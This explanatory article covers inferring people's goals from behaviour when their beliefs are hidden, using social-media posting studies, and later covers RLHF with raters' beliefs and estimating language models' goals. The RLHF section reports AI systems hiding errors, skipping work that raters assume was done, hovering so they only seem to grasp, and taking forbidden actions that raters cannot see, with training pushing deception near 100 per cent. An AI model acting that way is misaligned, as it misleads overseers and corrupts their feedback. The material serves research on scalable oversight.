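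They also ran a simulation with ten states, five actions and randomly chosen rewards. Given only one policy, their program found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost exactly but were wrong. They then added a second policy, from an agent with the same rewards who cared much less about the future. The program now recovered the rewards, up to a constant and a small numerical error, from each of six random starting points. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theory to three environments.

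An experimenter who can choose the environments doesn't have to wait for a change that happens to be informative. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies an experimenter who picks one environment after another and observes the best policy in each. For Ana, the sensible choice is the last row of the table, where the three predictions differ most.

### What the second environment must leave alone

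The theorem assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities Ana believes, because those are the ones she acts on. Suppose she wants likes and the site stops rewarding jokes, but she still thinks a joke has an even chance of bringing a large audience. She will post jokes 38 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that she knows the truth will set −2 + 0.5h equal to −0.5, get h = 3, and conclude that she values a large audience half as much as she does. If she hasn't noticed the change at all, she will go on posting jokes 73 per cent of the time and seem to love joking for its own sake. The observer should therefore tell her about the change and check that she has understood it.

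Ana's rewards must also stay the same. If she grows tired of jokes in the week the site changes, the observer will mistake her boredom for an interest in likes. Comparing two people on different sites avoids waiting for a change, but it requires both people to want the same things. If Ana posts jokes purely out of habit, she will do so 73 per cent of the time in every row of the table, just as if she enjoyed them. To tell habit from enjoyment, the observer would have to change something other than the audience, such as how much effort a joke takes.

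### Predictions that survive without a unique goal

Researchers often can't arrange a second environment. They can still safely predict how people will behave after some changes, because every reward function that fits the old behaviour leads to the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which changes have this property.

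Adding a known amount to a reward is safe, as with the bonus for Ana's photos. Removing an option is also safe if the remaining options still lead where they did before. Changing the transition probabilities or changing rewards by a percentage is generally not safe. Suppose the site makes every photo 10 per cent more rewarding, and Ana has a large audience. A photo was worth 9 to her if she wants likes, 5 if she wants an audience and 3 if she enjoys jokes, so the change adds 0.9, 0.5 or 0.3. The three explanations now predict that she will choose jokes 55, 63 and 67 per cent of the time.

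Percentage changes are common in real policies. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider a subsidy that covers part of a firm's cost of entering a market. Data on when firms enter and leave can't separate the entry cost, the running costs and the sale value of the business, so researchers often set one of them to zero. If they set the running costs to zero, business looks very profitable. The model then needs a high entry cost to explain why more firms don't enter, and a high sale value to explain why firms leave. This model fits the data perfectly, but it exaggerates how many more firms would enter and leave under a percentage subsidy. Setting the sale value to zero instead can make the model predict a change in the wrong direction.

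They found both kinds of prediction in data on American farmland. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. The researchers tested this assumption using farmland sale prices and rejected it. The old and new models still gave the same prediction of how land use would respond to a lasting change in the returns from crops. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

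Predicting behaviour also doesn't establish how much better or worse off a change would make people. The 2021 study shows that this can remain unknown even when every model agrees about what people will do.

If the models' predictions differ, the observer can report the whole range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, develop methods for this and use mild assumptions to narrow the range. Suppose the observer assumes only that Ana doesn't enjoy posting a joke more than posting a photo. Then h is at most 4, and if jokes start bringing a large audience only half the time, she will post them at most 62 per cent of the time, which may be precise enough for the site's purposes.

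### A way to check an inferred goal

These results suggest a procedure that an observer can follow before relying on an inferred goal:

1. Write down what the inference assumed about people's beliefs, then repeat it with other beliefs that they could plausibly hold.
2. Keep the conclusions that hold every time, and report the others with the beliefs they depend on.
3. Find a new setting in which the remaining explanations disagree, and write down what each one predicts there.
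4. Observe people in that setting, after checking that they know what has changed.

Suppose the observer knows that a large audience is worth 600 likes to Ana, but not how strongly she believes that jokes bring one. If b is the probability she assigns to this, the joke's advantage of 1 over a photo on the old site must equal the difference in their immediate rewards plus 3b. The observer calculates that difference for three values of b and, for each, predicts what Ana would do if she learned that her posts no longer affect her audience.

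| Assumed belief that a joke brings a large audience | Immediate reward of a joke compared with a photo | Predicted share of jokes once posts don't affect the audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 0.2 | +0.4 | 60% |

We can't conclude that Ana finds jokes less rewarding in themselves, because this is false if b is below a third. But all three predictions are below 73 per cent, so we can still expect her to post fewer jokes. How many fewer depends on b, so her behaviour in the new setting would also help to show what she had believed.

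Assumptions other than those about beliefs are also worth varying. In the main model that Wiswall and Zafar used, a 1 per cent rise in expected earnings from economics or business raised the chance of graduating in it by about 0.04 per cent. When they assumed that students don't mind risk, the figure was 0.85 per cent. They had reason to prefer the first figure because they had asked students how uncertain their earnings were. Someone without those answers could not have chosen between the two. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) examines assumptions about the noise in people's choices. Researchers rely on these assumptions both when they infer the rewards and when they use those rewards to predict behaviour.

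The fourth step can also show that every explanation on the list is wrong. If Ana learned that her posts no longer affected her audience and began posting jokes 90 per cent of the time, no value of b could explain the change. The observer would have to look for something the model had left out, such as a friend who had started replying to her jokes.

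## When beliefs change over time

Most of the methods so far assume that a person's beliefs stay the same while the observer is watching. But someone who posts jokes soon finds out how well the jokes do, and may then post something else while still wanting the same thing.

Nina wants her posts to succeed and doesn't care whether they are jokes or photos. She isn't sure how often each kind succeeds, so she gives some probability to every possible success rate. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta(a, b) distribution. Its mean, a/(a + b), is the chance she gives the next post of that kind of succeeding. Under Bayes' rule, each success adds one to a and each failure adds one to b.

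Nina starts with Beta(4, 2) for jokes and Beta(3, 2) for photos, so she gives a joke a 4/6 chance of succeeding and a photo a 3/5 chance. She schedules three jokes for the weekend, and on Monday she sees that all three failed. Her belief about jokes is now Beta(4, 5), with a mean of 4/9, so she switches to photos. Later she sees four of her friends' jokes succeed. If she counts these as evidence about her own jokes, the mean rises to 8/13 and she switches back.

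| What Nina has just seen | Chance she gives a joke | Chance she gives a photo | Posts | What an observer concludes if the model fixes her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.67 | 0.60 | jokes | she wants success |
| Three of her jokes fail | 0.44 | 0.60 | photos | she has come to like photos |
| Four friends' jokes succeed | 0.62 | 0.60 | jokes | she has stopped liking photos |

The observer in the last column still thinks Nina gives a joke a 4/6 chance on Monday. On that assumption, each photo lowers her expected number of successes by about 0.07, so she must enjoy photos themselves enough to make up for the loss. The observer will also expect her to keep posting photos after her friends' jokes succeed.

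### Trying something without liking it

Omar has posted hundreds of photos, and 60 per cent of them succeeded. He has never posted a video and thinks every success rate for videos is equally likely (a Beta(1, 1) prior), so he gives a video a 0.5 chance of succeeding. He plans to post ten more times before he leaves the site.

Ten photos would bring him six successes on average. Instead, he could post one video, continue with videos if it succeeds, and go back to photos if it fails. A success would raise his estimate for videos to 2/3, so he can expect:

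0.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 6.2 successes

So Omar posts the video, although he expects it to do worse than a photo. An observer who considers only the next post will conclude that he enjoys making videos. If he had only three posts left, the same plan would bring 1.77 successes on average, compared with 1.8 from photos, and he wouldn't try it. He should explore less as he runs out of posts, but if he simply liked videos, having fewer posts left would give him no reason to favour them less.

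Nina doesn't explore. Once she has switched to photos, she gets no more evidence from her own jokes, so if those three were just unlucky she may never find out. In *Can A User Anticipate What Her Followers Want?*, De, Singla and colleagues (2019) worked out how much a user can lose by not exploring. The user in their model wants feedback from her followers, may care more about some followers than others, and has her own taste in topics. Her belief about how likely each follower is to respond to each topic is a Beta distribution.

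If she learns only from her own posts and always chooses the topic that looks best, her expected loss, measured against a user who knows the followers' tastes, grows in proportion to the number of posts. The proof uses the example of a user with one follower and two topics that look equally good to her. If she picks the worse one and the follower happens to like it, her estimate for that topic rises, so she picks it again and may never try the other.

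She does much better if she draws a success rate at random from each belief and posts the topic with the highest draw. Her loss then grows only with the logarithm of the number of posts. Under this rule, Nina would have posted jokes 60 per cent of the time at first and 27 per cent after the three failures. Those later jokes would be how she discovered that she had been unlucky, though they could easily be mistaken for a lingering fondness for jokes.

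De and colleagues also show that the user does not need to explore if she can see how her followers respond to other people's posts on every topic. Her loss per post shrinks towards zero even if she always chooses the topic that looks best. An observer who records only the likes on her own posts would miss this evidence, and might mistake what she learned from it for a change of taste.

### Forgetting

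Beliefs can also change when nothing new happens. Suppose Nina's memory of the three failures fades by half each month, while her view of photos stays the same. The failures count as 1.5 after one month, 0.75 after two and 0.375 after three, so her estimate of the chance that a joke will succeed rises from 0.44 to 0.53, 0.59 and 0.63. In the third month she goes back to jokes. An observer who assumes that she remembers everything will think her tastes have changed.

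Many models of learning include forgetting in a simpler form. After each result, the person moves their estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The number α is the learning rate. If it is 0.2, the latest result has a weight of 0.2, and the result ten posts earlier has a weight of about 0.02. Under the Beta rule, every result counts equally, however old it is. Giving less weight to old results is sensible if followers' tastes change.

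### Evidence that people learn from likes

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) examined how long people waited between posts, using over one million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. Its model came from research on how quickly rats press a lever for food. In the model, posting again soon takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. The user keeps a running estimate of how many likes posting brings, updates it with a learning rate, and posts sooner when the estimate is high.

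The researchers compared this learning model with one in which each person posts at a steady average pace regardless of likes. The learning model was better for about 70 per cent of the Instagram users. When its estimate of a user's rewards was high rather than low, the average gap between posts was shorter by about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours. On the forums, the difference was between 8 and 18 per cent. One of the four types of user the researchers identified hardly responded to likes.

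These are correlations, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes during a 25-minute session. Each meme received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when likes were scarce.

The experiment is good evidence that likes affect how quickly people post. But as in the earlier experiment on sharing conspiracy theories, the likes may have changed what people expected, what they wanted, or both.

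Lindström and colleagues modelled when people post, but Nina changed what she posted. De and colleagues studied people's choice of topics on Twitter and Reddit. For each user, they tested whether a model in which followers' feedback influenced the sequence of topics fitted better than one in which the user had a fixed taste for each topic. The feedback model fitted better for 53 to 82 per cent of users in three Twitter datasets and 28 to 43 per cent in three Reddit datasets. The Twitter datasets were small and covered only people whose followers often retweeted them. Because the alternative was a fixed taste, the test could also mistake a changing taste for learning from feedback. For example, one dataset was about Iran's 2009 election, and news from Iran could have made users and their followers more interested in the same hashtag at the same time.

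*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes the largest experiment, which involved 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. For two weeks, Twitter boosted the tweets of a randomly chosen third of these users by multiplying the tweets' ranking scores by 16. The boosted users couldn't see that Twitter was showing their tweets more often, but they received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the others.

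The researchers then measured what people did in the two weeks after the boost ended. They estimate that each additional like, retweet or reply led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on the site and write 0.042 more tweets. The time estimate depends heavily on the statistical method, and a simpler one that assumes everybody responds equally gives 0.8 seconds. Responses varied greatly between users, and the most responsive 1 per cent spent an average of 2.36 more minutes on the site.

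Mummalaneni and colleagues interpret a user's response as the extra utility they get from one more like, retweet or reply. But people who value likes equally can respond differently because of their beliefs. Suppose one user's belief about the chance that their tweets succeed is Beta(4, 2) and another's is Beta(40, 20). Both users give their next tweet a 0.67 chance of success. After one success, the first user's estimate rises to 0.71 while the second's barely changes, so the first has more reason to tweet again.

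The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers, but to use Twitter less regularly. Perhaps they cared more about attention than others did, or perhaps they had assumed that nobody was reading their tweets any more and were pleasantly surprised. The researchers say they didn't examine why some users responded more than others.

### Habit or settled belief

Anderson and Wood (2023) argue in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior* that likes matter less once posting becomes a habit that a familiar cue, such as the app's icon, triggers with little thought. They reanalysed Instagram data that Lindström and colleagues had used and found that likes sped up posting mainly among people who posted infrequently.

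They then followed 121 Facebook users for a week, while assistants checked for new reactions about every 15 minutes. People with weak posting habits posted again sooner after a post that received many positive reactions. People with strong habits did not, although they said they cared about feedback at least as much and predicted that it would make them post more.

Their answers make it unlikely that habitual posters had lost interest in likes. But someone who posts deliberately could also ignore the reactions to their last post if long experience has settled their beliefs. If Nina's belief about jokes were Beta(400, 200), one failed joke would lower her estimate only from 66.7 to 66.6 per cent. She would keep posting jokes because she still wanted success and had good reason to expect it.

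A redesign of Facebook in April 2007 provides better evidence of habit. The new design displayed friends' posts more prominently and invited users to say what they were doing. Anderson and Wood compared how quickly 5,319 people posted in the month before and the month after. People who had posted about once a week sped up, while people who had posted daily slowed down. The daily posters returned to their old pace over the following months. In an earlier study, Anderson and Wood (2021) found that a 2008 redesign also impeded posting among frequent users, but not among others.

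A settled belief about likes doesn't explain why frequent posters slowed down, because the new design gave them no obvious reason to expect fewer likes. A habit that depends on familiar cues does explain it. However, the researchers had no comparison group that kept the old design, and frequent posters may just have had more to relearn. The following tests would separate the two explanations more clearly, for a person who posts only to get likes:

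| Change | If the person has a settled belief | If the person has a habit |
|---|---|---|
| One post gets unusually few likes | carries on | carries on |
| The person learns, and accepts, that future posts will get no likes | stops | carries on, at least for a while |
| The layout changes but the likes and the effort of posting do not | carries on | slows down until the new layout is familiar |

Many people probably combine habit with learning. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users timed their posts. The models that fit best combined learning from likes with a tendency to repeat one's recent pace, and they fit better than the model Lindström and colleagues used. Habit had more weight for frequent posters.

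The researchers also simulated each model to look for a sign of learning. Simulated users posted again sooner after a post got more likes than their recent posts had, but only in the models with learning. Real users also posted sooner after such posts. This is good evidence against a purely habitual process, but the evidence for habit is less clear, because a person with a settled belief will also keep posting at their recent pace. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats all posts as the same action, so it would miss Nina's switch from jokes to photos if she kept posting equally often.

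### What an observer needs to separate learning from a change of taste

Suppose Nina might also enjoy one kind of post more than the other. Let j be the chance of success she gives a joke, f the chance she gives a photo, v the value she puts on a success, and w how much more she enjoys posting a joke than a photo. At time t, the joke's advantage is:

Dₜ = v(jₜ − fₜ) + wₜ

Under the noisy choice rule, how often she posts jokes reveals Dₜ. But if her beliefs and her enjoyment can both change freely, a change in either could explain any change in Dₜ. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because each week adds new unknowns.

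Knowing what evidence Nina saw helps the observer. If she never opened the app on Monday, she doesn't know her jokes failed. An observer who assumes she does know will expect photos, and may interpret her next joke as a new fondness for jokes.

The observer also needs an updating rule, which describes how evidence changes the person's beliefs. The Beta rule lowers her estimate for jokes from 0.67 to 0.44 after the three failures. With a learning rate of 0.02, it falls only to 0.63, still above her estimate of 0.60 for photos. If she wants only success, the Beta rule therefore predicts her switch to photos, but with the slow learning rate the switch would suggest a change of taste. The observer could ask for her estimates before and after she sees the results, and use her answers to choose between the rules.

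Finally, the observer needs to watch the same person more than once. Suppose Nina follows the Beta rule and v and w stay the same. She posts jokes 73 per cent of the time before the failures and 38 per cent afterwards, which means that D falls from 1 to −0.5:

v × (4/6 − 3/5) + w = 1
v × (4/9 − 3/5) + w = −0.5

The solution is v = 6.75 and w = 0.55, so she wants success but also enjoys jokes a little more than photos. The observer couldn't have separated these two motives using only the first equation. Her learning made the inference easier because her beliefs changed by a known amount while her tastes stayed the same.

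A third observation can test the assumption that her tastes are stable. If two of her photos then fail, her estimate of a photo's chance of success falls to 3/7, and she should post jokes 66 per cent of the time. If she still posts them only 38 per cent of the time, either her tastes have changed or the observer has the wrong updating rule. In practice, each result changes her belief before the observer can measure such percentages, so researchers fit a model to the whole sequence of posts, calculating her belief before each one.

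Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have mostly assumed that the person has finished learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found small examples in which observing a learner revealed more about preferences than observing someone who already knew the task and made random errors. They also found that assuming the wrong model of learning can lead to poor inferences. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) describes a way to learn from data how people update their goals and understanding of physics, so researchers don't have to choose a rule in advance.

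An observer may be able to infer preferences without assuming a full updating rule. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what an observer can infer by assuming only that the learner eventually does well. In one version of this assumption, the learner's average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero; in another, its behaviour approaches the noisy choice rule. They prove that some methods of inferring the reward are reliable under these assumptions, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

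### Why averages are not enough

People can learn and change their behaviour while the group's average stays the same. Suppose a survey finds that 60 of 100 users mostly posted jokes in January, and that 60 of another 100 did so in June. In between, a third of the people who posted jokes may have seen them fail and switched to photos, while an equal number switched from photos to jokes after their photos failed.

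An average can also change when no individual does. If people who love jokes leave the site and people who love photos join, the share of jokes falls without anyone learning anything or changing their tastes. Even when the same people stay, the average can hide how they changed. If ten people suddenly give up jokes, one each week, the share of jokes falls by ten percentage points a week. An observer who sees only that share might conclude that everyone was slowly losing interest in jokes.

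A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems because the groups it compares are similar at the start. The average difference between boosted and ordinary Twitter users is therefore good evidence that the boost changed behaviour, but it does not show whose beliefs or tastes changed. Without randomisation, comparing different people can even suggest the opposite of the true effect. In Anderson and Wood's Facebook study, people with stronger posting habits generally received fewer reactions per post. Someone who compared only these averages might conclude that reactions discourage posting, although people with weak habits posted again sooner after a post that received more reactions.

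## Inferring human values and AI goals when beliefs are hidden

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate what a system has done and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. Developers use the ratings as evidence of what the raters value, but a rating also depends on what the rater thinks happened. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

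Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked in *When Your AIs Deceive You* how much developers could learn from such ratings if they knew what the rater believed. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré developed the idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treating a rating as a judgement of the behaviour the rater believed had occurred. If the raters thought the hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that they value holding it, but not that they value hovering in front of it.

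### Two value functions with the same ratings

The 2024 paper represents a belief as a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced what the rater saw. Nobody forms beliefs that detailed about a log with thousands of lines, so Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features that the rater cares about. The value of a behaviour to the rater is:

Σ (amount of the feature present) × (value of the feature)

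The rating has the same form, but uses the rater's beliefs about the features:

Σ (amount of the feature the rater believes is present) × (value of the feature)

Suppose Rosa is rating the robot hand and cares about two features, whether the hand holds the ball and whether it dents the ball. The fingers can block her camera's view. Whenever the hand covers the ball, she is sure the hand is holding it and thinks there is an even chance that the ball is being dented. The table shows two sets of values she might have.

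| | Rosa dislikes dents | Rosa likes dents |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holding the ball | 10 | 6 |
| Value of a dent | −4 | 4 |
| Her rating when the hand covers the ball | 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 8 | 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 |
| Her rating when it doesn't | 0 | 0 |
| True value of holding without denting | 10 | 6 |
| True value of holding and denting | 6 | 10 |
| True value of hovering in front | 0 | 0 |

A system that assumes Rosa saw what really happened will give hovering a value of 8. If hovering is easier than grasping, the robot will learn to hover. A system that accounts for her beliefs avoids this mistake, because under both sets of values she gave the 8 for holding the ball. But it still can't determine whether the robot should grip gently or hard, and more ratings of the same kind of video won't help.

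In practice, people usually compare two behaviours instead of giving each one a number. Lang and colleagues assume that people choose between them by the noisy choice rule, using the value they expect each behaviour to have given what they saw. Comparisons show only differences in value, so the values are known only up to a constant, but adding the same constant to every behaviour's value doesn't change which behaviour is best. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy either, as long as the environment stays the same. The tie between Rosa's two sets of values is worse, because what the robot should do now depends on which set is correct.

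### When the ambiguity disappears

Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of changes to the value function that would leave all the ratings the same but alter the value of something the system could do. In Rosa's case, one such change adds 1 to the value of holding and subtracts 2 from the value of a dent. If no such change exists, there is no ambiguity.

Showing the rater sufficiently varied behaviour can guarantee this. The examples are varied enough if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the rater believes are present in the examples. Suppose a second camera lets Rosa see that the hand is holding the ball without denting it. She now rates the behaviour 10 if she dislikes dents and 6 if she likes them. Together with her earlier rating of 8, this new rating determines both values.

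An observer can work out the rater's values even when her beliefs are false, as long as the observer knows what she believes. Suppose a trick of the light convinces her that a hovering hand is holding the ball and denting it. Her rating will be 6 if she dislikes dents and 10 if she likes them, so the observer can tell which is true. A feature she never notices is a bigger problem. Lang and Forré describe someone who rates computer code and always misses a security flaw. A value function that rewards such flaws fits the ratings as well as the true one. In their example, adding one piece of code in which the rater does notice a flaw removes the ambiguity, even if the rater still misses the first one.

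Outside knowledge can serve the same purpose. If the observer knows that a dent is exactly as bad for Rosa as holding the ball is good, they can infer from her rating of 8 that holding is worth 16 and a dent −16. Knowing only that she doesn't like dents would rule out a hard grip, but holding could be worth anything from 8 upwards.

### Small mistakes about beliefs

Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity. If ρ is the size of the error in the beliefs, and is small enough, then:

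size of the error in the inferred values ≤ ρ × (size of the true values) × Q

Q depends on the rater's beliefs and can be large. Suppose Rosa dislikes dents and has rated both the covered ball and the gentle hold. If the observer thinks she gave a dent a 0.4 chance in the first video, when she really gave it 0.5, the observer will infer that a dent is worth −5 to her instead of −4. The error is modest because her beliefs about the two videos were very different.

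Now suppose Rosa never saw the gentle hold, and the two videos she watched led her to put the chance of a dent at 0.5 and 0.4. Her ratings are 8 and 8.4. An observer who assumes 0.45 for the first video and correctly assumes 0.4 for the second will infer that a dent is worth −8, twice its true value. An observer who instead assumes 0.35 for the first will infer +8, as if Rosa liked dents. The theorem still holds, but here the observer's error must be very small to count as "small enough".

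Lang and Forré suggest replacing the exact description with a richer set of features, taken from inside a large AI model, that can represent the rater's features and beliefs. To imitate what the rater would miss, developers could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call the prompting idea speculative. One reason for doubt is that a model can imitate a person's answers without sharing the person's blind spots internally.

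### Simulated raters

Lang and colleagues tested the basic idea on a simulated software assistant that has to install two programs. A simulated rater sees only a log. In one task, the assistant can hide error messages from the second installation. In the other, it can produce a long log, which annoys the rater. When the log has no message about the second program, the rater has to guess what that means.

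| Task | Rater's belief when the log is silent | Ordinary method learns to | Method that knows the beliefs learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be hidden | 50% chance of a hidden failure | hide errors | hide errors |
| Errors can be hidden | 90% chance of a hidden failure | install openly | skip the installation (best) |
| Long log available | 90% chance that the installation worked | skip the installation | install with a normal log (best) |
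| Long log available | 10% chance that the installation worked | install with a long log | install with a normal log (best) |

The ordinary method failed in all four cases, in two ways. Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for making the assistant look better than it is, which it does by hiding errors or by skipping work that a trusting rater will assume was done. Producing a long log is overjustification, which means sacrificing too much to show that the work is good. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the observations are deterministic and the ordinary method learns a policy that isn't the best one, the policy must show at least one of these faults.

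The method that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the other case because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The second case had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the method's success there to luck. The conditions were also ideal, because the learning program had the simulated rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities.

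The incentive to mislead can also be strong in more realistic agents. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that some language models deceived raters before any further training. When the models could take helpful but forbidden actions that the rater couldn't see, training them for success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100 per cent on every task. The paper's training method brought the rate close to zero.

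### Real raters

There is less evidence about real people. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which people had little time or expertise to check language models' answers and programs. The models misled them into overestimating the models' performance. The study confirms that raters' beliefs can be wrong in a way that matters, but it doesn't test whether modelling those beliefs would recover what the raters value.

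Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, came closer by changing what raters believed. They studied beliefs about what a system can do rather than what it has done. In their example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car arrives and −90 if it goes over the edge, and the long road is worth 6. A rater should prefer the short road only if they think the chance of an accident is below 4 per cent. Two raters who want the same thing will therefore choose different roads if only one of them trusts the car. A developer who assumes that raters expect perfect driving will wrongly conclude that the rater who chose the long road doesn't mind a long journey.

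In an experiment with people, Dandekar and colleagues found that simple prompts about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour the participants preferred. This is direct evidence that real raters' preferences depend on their beliefs. It also suggests that telling raters how capable the system is likely to be after training could help, since training in simulations often went worse when raters assumed the system would act perfectly. The experiment didn't attempt the harder task of inferring people's values from their ratings and beliefs.

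### Estimating what language models want

Developers also need to know what goals the AI systems themselves have. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) argues that it is increasingly useful to describe and predict AI agents in terms of goals and beliefs, while accepting that calculators and compilers have no goals. In this sense, an agent's goals and beliefs are whatever explains and predicts its behaviour, whether or not it has experiences.

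Abels and colleagues estimated such goals for three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games with a scripted partner for between one and five rounds, and received ten tokens in every round:

- In the public goods game, a contribution raises the players' total earnings but costs the contributor more than it returns to them.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose some of the tokens they kept if they contribute too little between them.
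- In the common-pool game, both draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

If X is the model's total earnings, Y its partner's, and E the effect on the environment, the utility of an outcome is proportional to:

m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − e × |X − Y| + g × E

Here m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings, e is the weight on equality, and g is the weight on the environment. A negative e represents a preference for inequality. The absolute values of m, e and g must add up to one, so they describe relative priorities.

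The method also allows for imperfect decisions. A model may plan only one round ahead, repeat its last action, give less weight to later rounds, choose noisily or sometimes choose at random. The researchers inferred these tendencies together with the preferences, using the same kind of Bayesian method used to infer the walker's tastes and beliefs. They ran 500 scenarios for each game, varying the stakes, starting earnings and partners, and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure the models' consistency.

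Without instructions about what to value, the models looked much more selfish in the games than in standard tests of preferences. In the tests, all three gave about equal weight to their own earnings and other people's. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was also much lower than in the tests.

The researchers then wrote 24 personas to tell the models what to value, such as only the environment, or money and equality in equal parts. The correlation between the assigned and estimated values was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the tests. The estimates separated extreme personas well but recovered the exact balance of values less accurately. For models told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423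 in the common-pool game. The common-pool game may be less informative because leaving some of the stock alone can raise a player's own earnings as well as protect the environment.

If a model's estimated preferences differ from those in its assigned persona, the model may not have followed its instructions, or the estimate may be wrong. To check, Abels and colleagues predicted choices they had held back from the estimation. The estimated preferences predicted these choices better than the instructed ones did, even when both sets of predictions allowed for imperfect decisions. This suggests that many of the differences were real features of how the models played.

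### What the model expects from its partner

All these estimates depend on what the model expected its partner to do. Suppose each token contributed to the public goods game returns 0.6 tokens to each player, and two rounds remain. If the model contributes one token, it loses 0.4 tokens in that round. But if the partner copies the model's last action, the partner will contribute an extra token in the next round, which returns another 0.6 to the model. The model then gains 0.2 tokens overall, so it has a reason to contribute even if it cares only about its own earnings.

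An analyst who wrongly thinks the model expects its partner's contribution to be fixed will calculate that the choice loses the model 0.4 and gains the partner 0.6. To explain the choice without assuming the model made a mistake, the analyst needs 0.6a to exceed 0.4(1 − a), where a is the weight the model puts on its partner's payoff. This means a must be above 0.4, so a completely selfish model would look quite generous.

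Abels and colleagues reduced this risk by telling the model the partner's rule and using the same rule in their calculations. The estimates still assume that the model understood the rule and expected the partner to follow it. Even in the last round, when partners could no longer respond to what the models did, the models earned more for themselves than the standard tests had predicted, so wrong assumptions about how they planned ahead can't fully explain their apparent selfishness. If the partner adapts, or the model has to guess the partner's rule, an analyst would also have to measure or infer what the model expects.

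### Recovering an agent's beliefs when the goal is known

An agent with a good goal can still be unsafe if its beliefs are false. Levine gives the example of a drone whose goal is to deliver a pizza, but whose map labels a motorway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. If we already know an agent's goal, its behaviour can reveal a great deal about its beliefs.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered an agent that makes good decisions under a large range of changes to its environment, such as forcing one variable to take a particular value. They proved that an observer who knows the agent's utility function, and sees what it does after each change, can recover a causal model of the environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and so what would happen if somebody intervened.

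Suppose a drone can leave a pizza at the back door or on the front step. The back door is worth 1 if the garden gate is open and 0 if it is shut, while the front step is always worth 0.3. An observer wants to know whether the drone treats the garden sprinkler as affecting the gate. The observer tells the drone that somebody will turn the sprinkler on with probability m, and will otherwise lock the gate. If x is the chance the drone gives to the gate being open when somebody turns on the sprinkler, the back door is worth mx. The drone should switch from the front step to the back door when mx reaches 0.3.

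The observer raises m until the drone switches. If it switches at m = 0.75, the chance x is 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. The observer repeats the test with somebody turning the sprinkler off, and the drone switches at m = 0.375, so x is 0.8. The drone therefore acts as if turning on the sprinkler makes the gate less likely to be open. If it had learned only that sprinklers tend to run when gates are shut, it would have switched at the same value of m in both tests.

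This is close to Ramsey's method of measuring belief, but the theorem also links belief to truth. If the drone makes the best choice after every change, its switching points must match the real probabilities, so the behaviour of an agent that performs well across all these changes must contain an accurate causal model. If it performs slightly less well, the observer recovers an approximate model. The theorem covers variables that affect the agent's utility, and its basic form assumes that the agent's choice doesn't influence them. It also requires the best decision to depend on the environment, because if the same decision were always best, making it would reveal nothing about the agent's causal model.

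The observer must know the utility function too. Someone who thought the front step was worth only 0.15 would infer chances of 0.2 and 0.4 from the same switching points, and neither answer would look wrong. An observer can therefore use the theorem to recover beliefs from a known goal, as in the tennis study, but not when both are unknown.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

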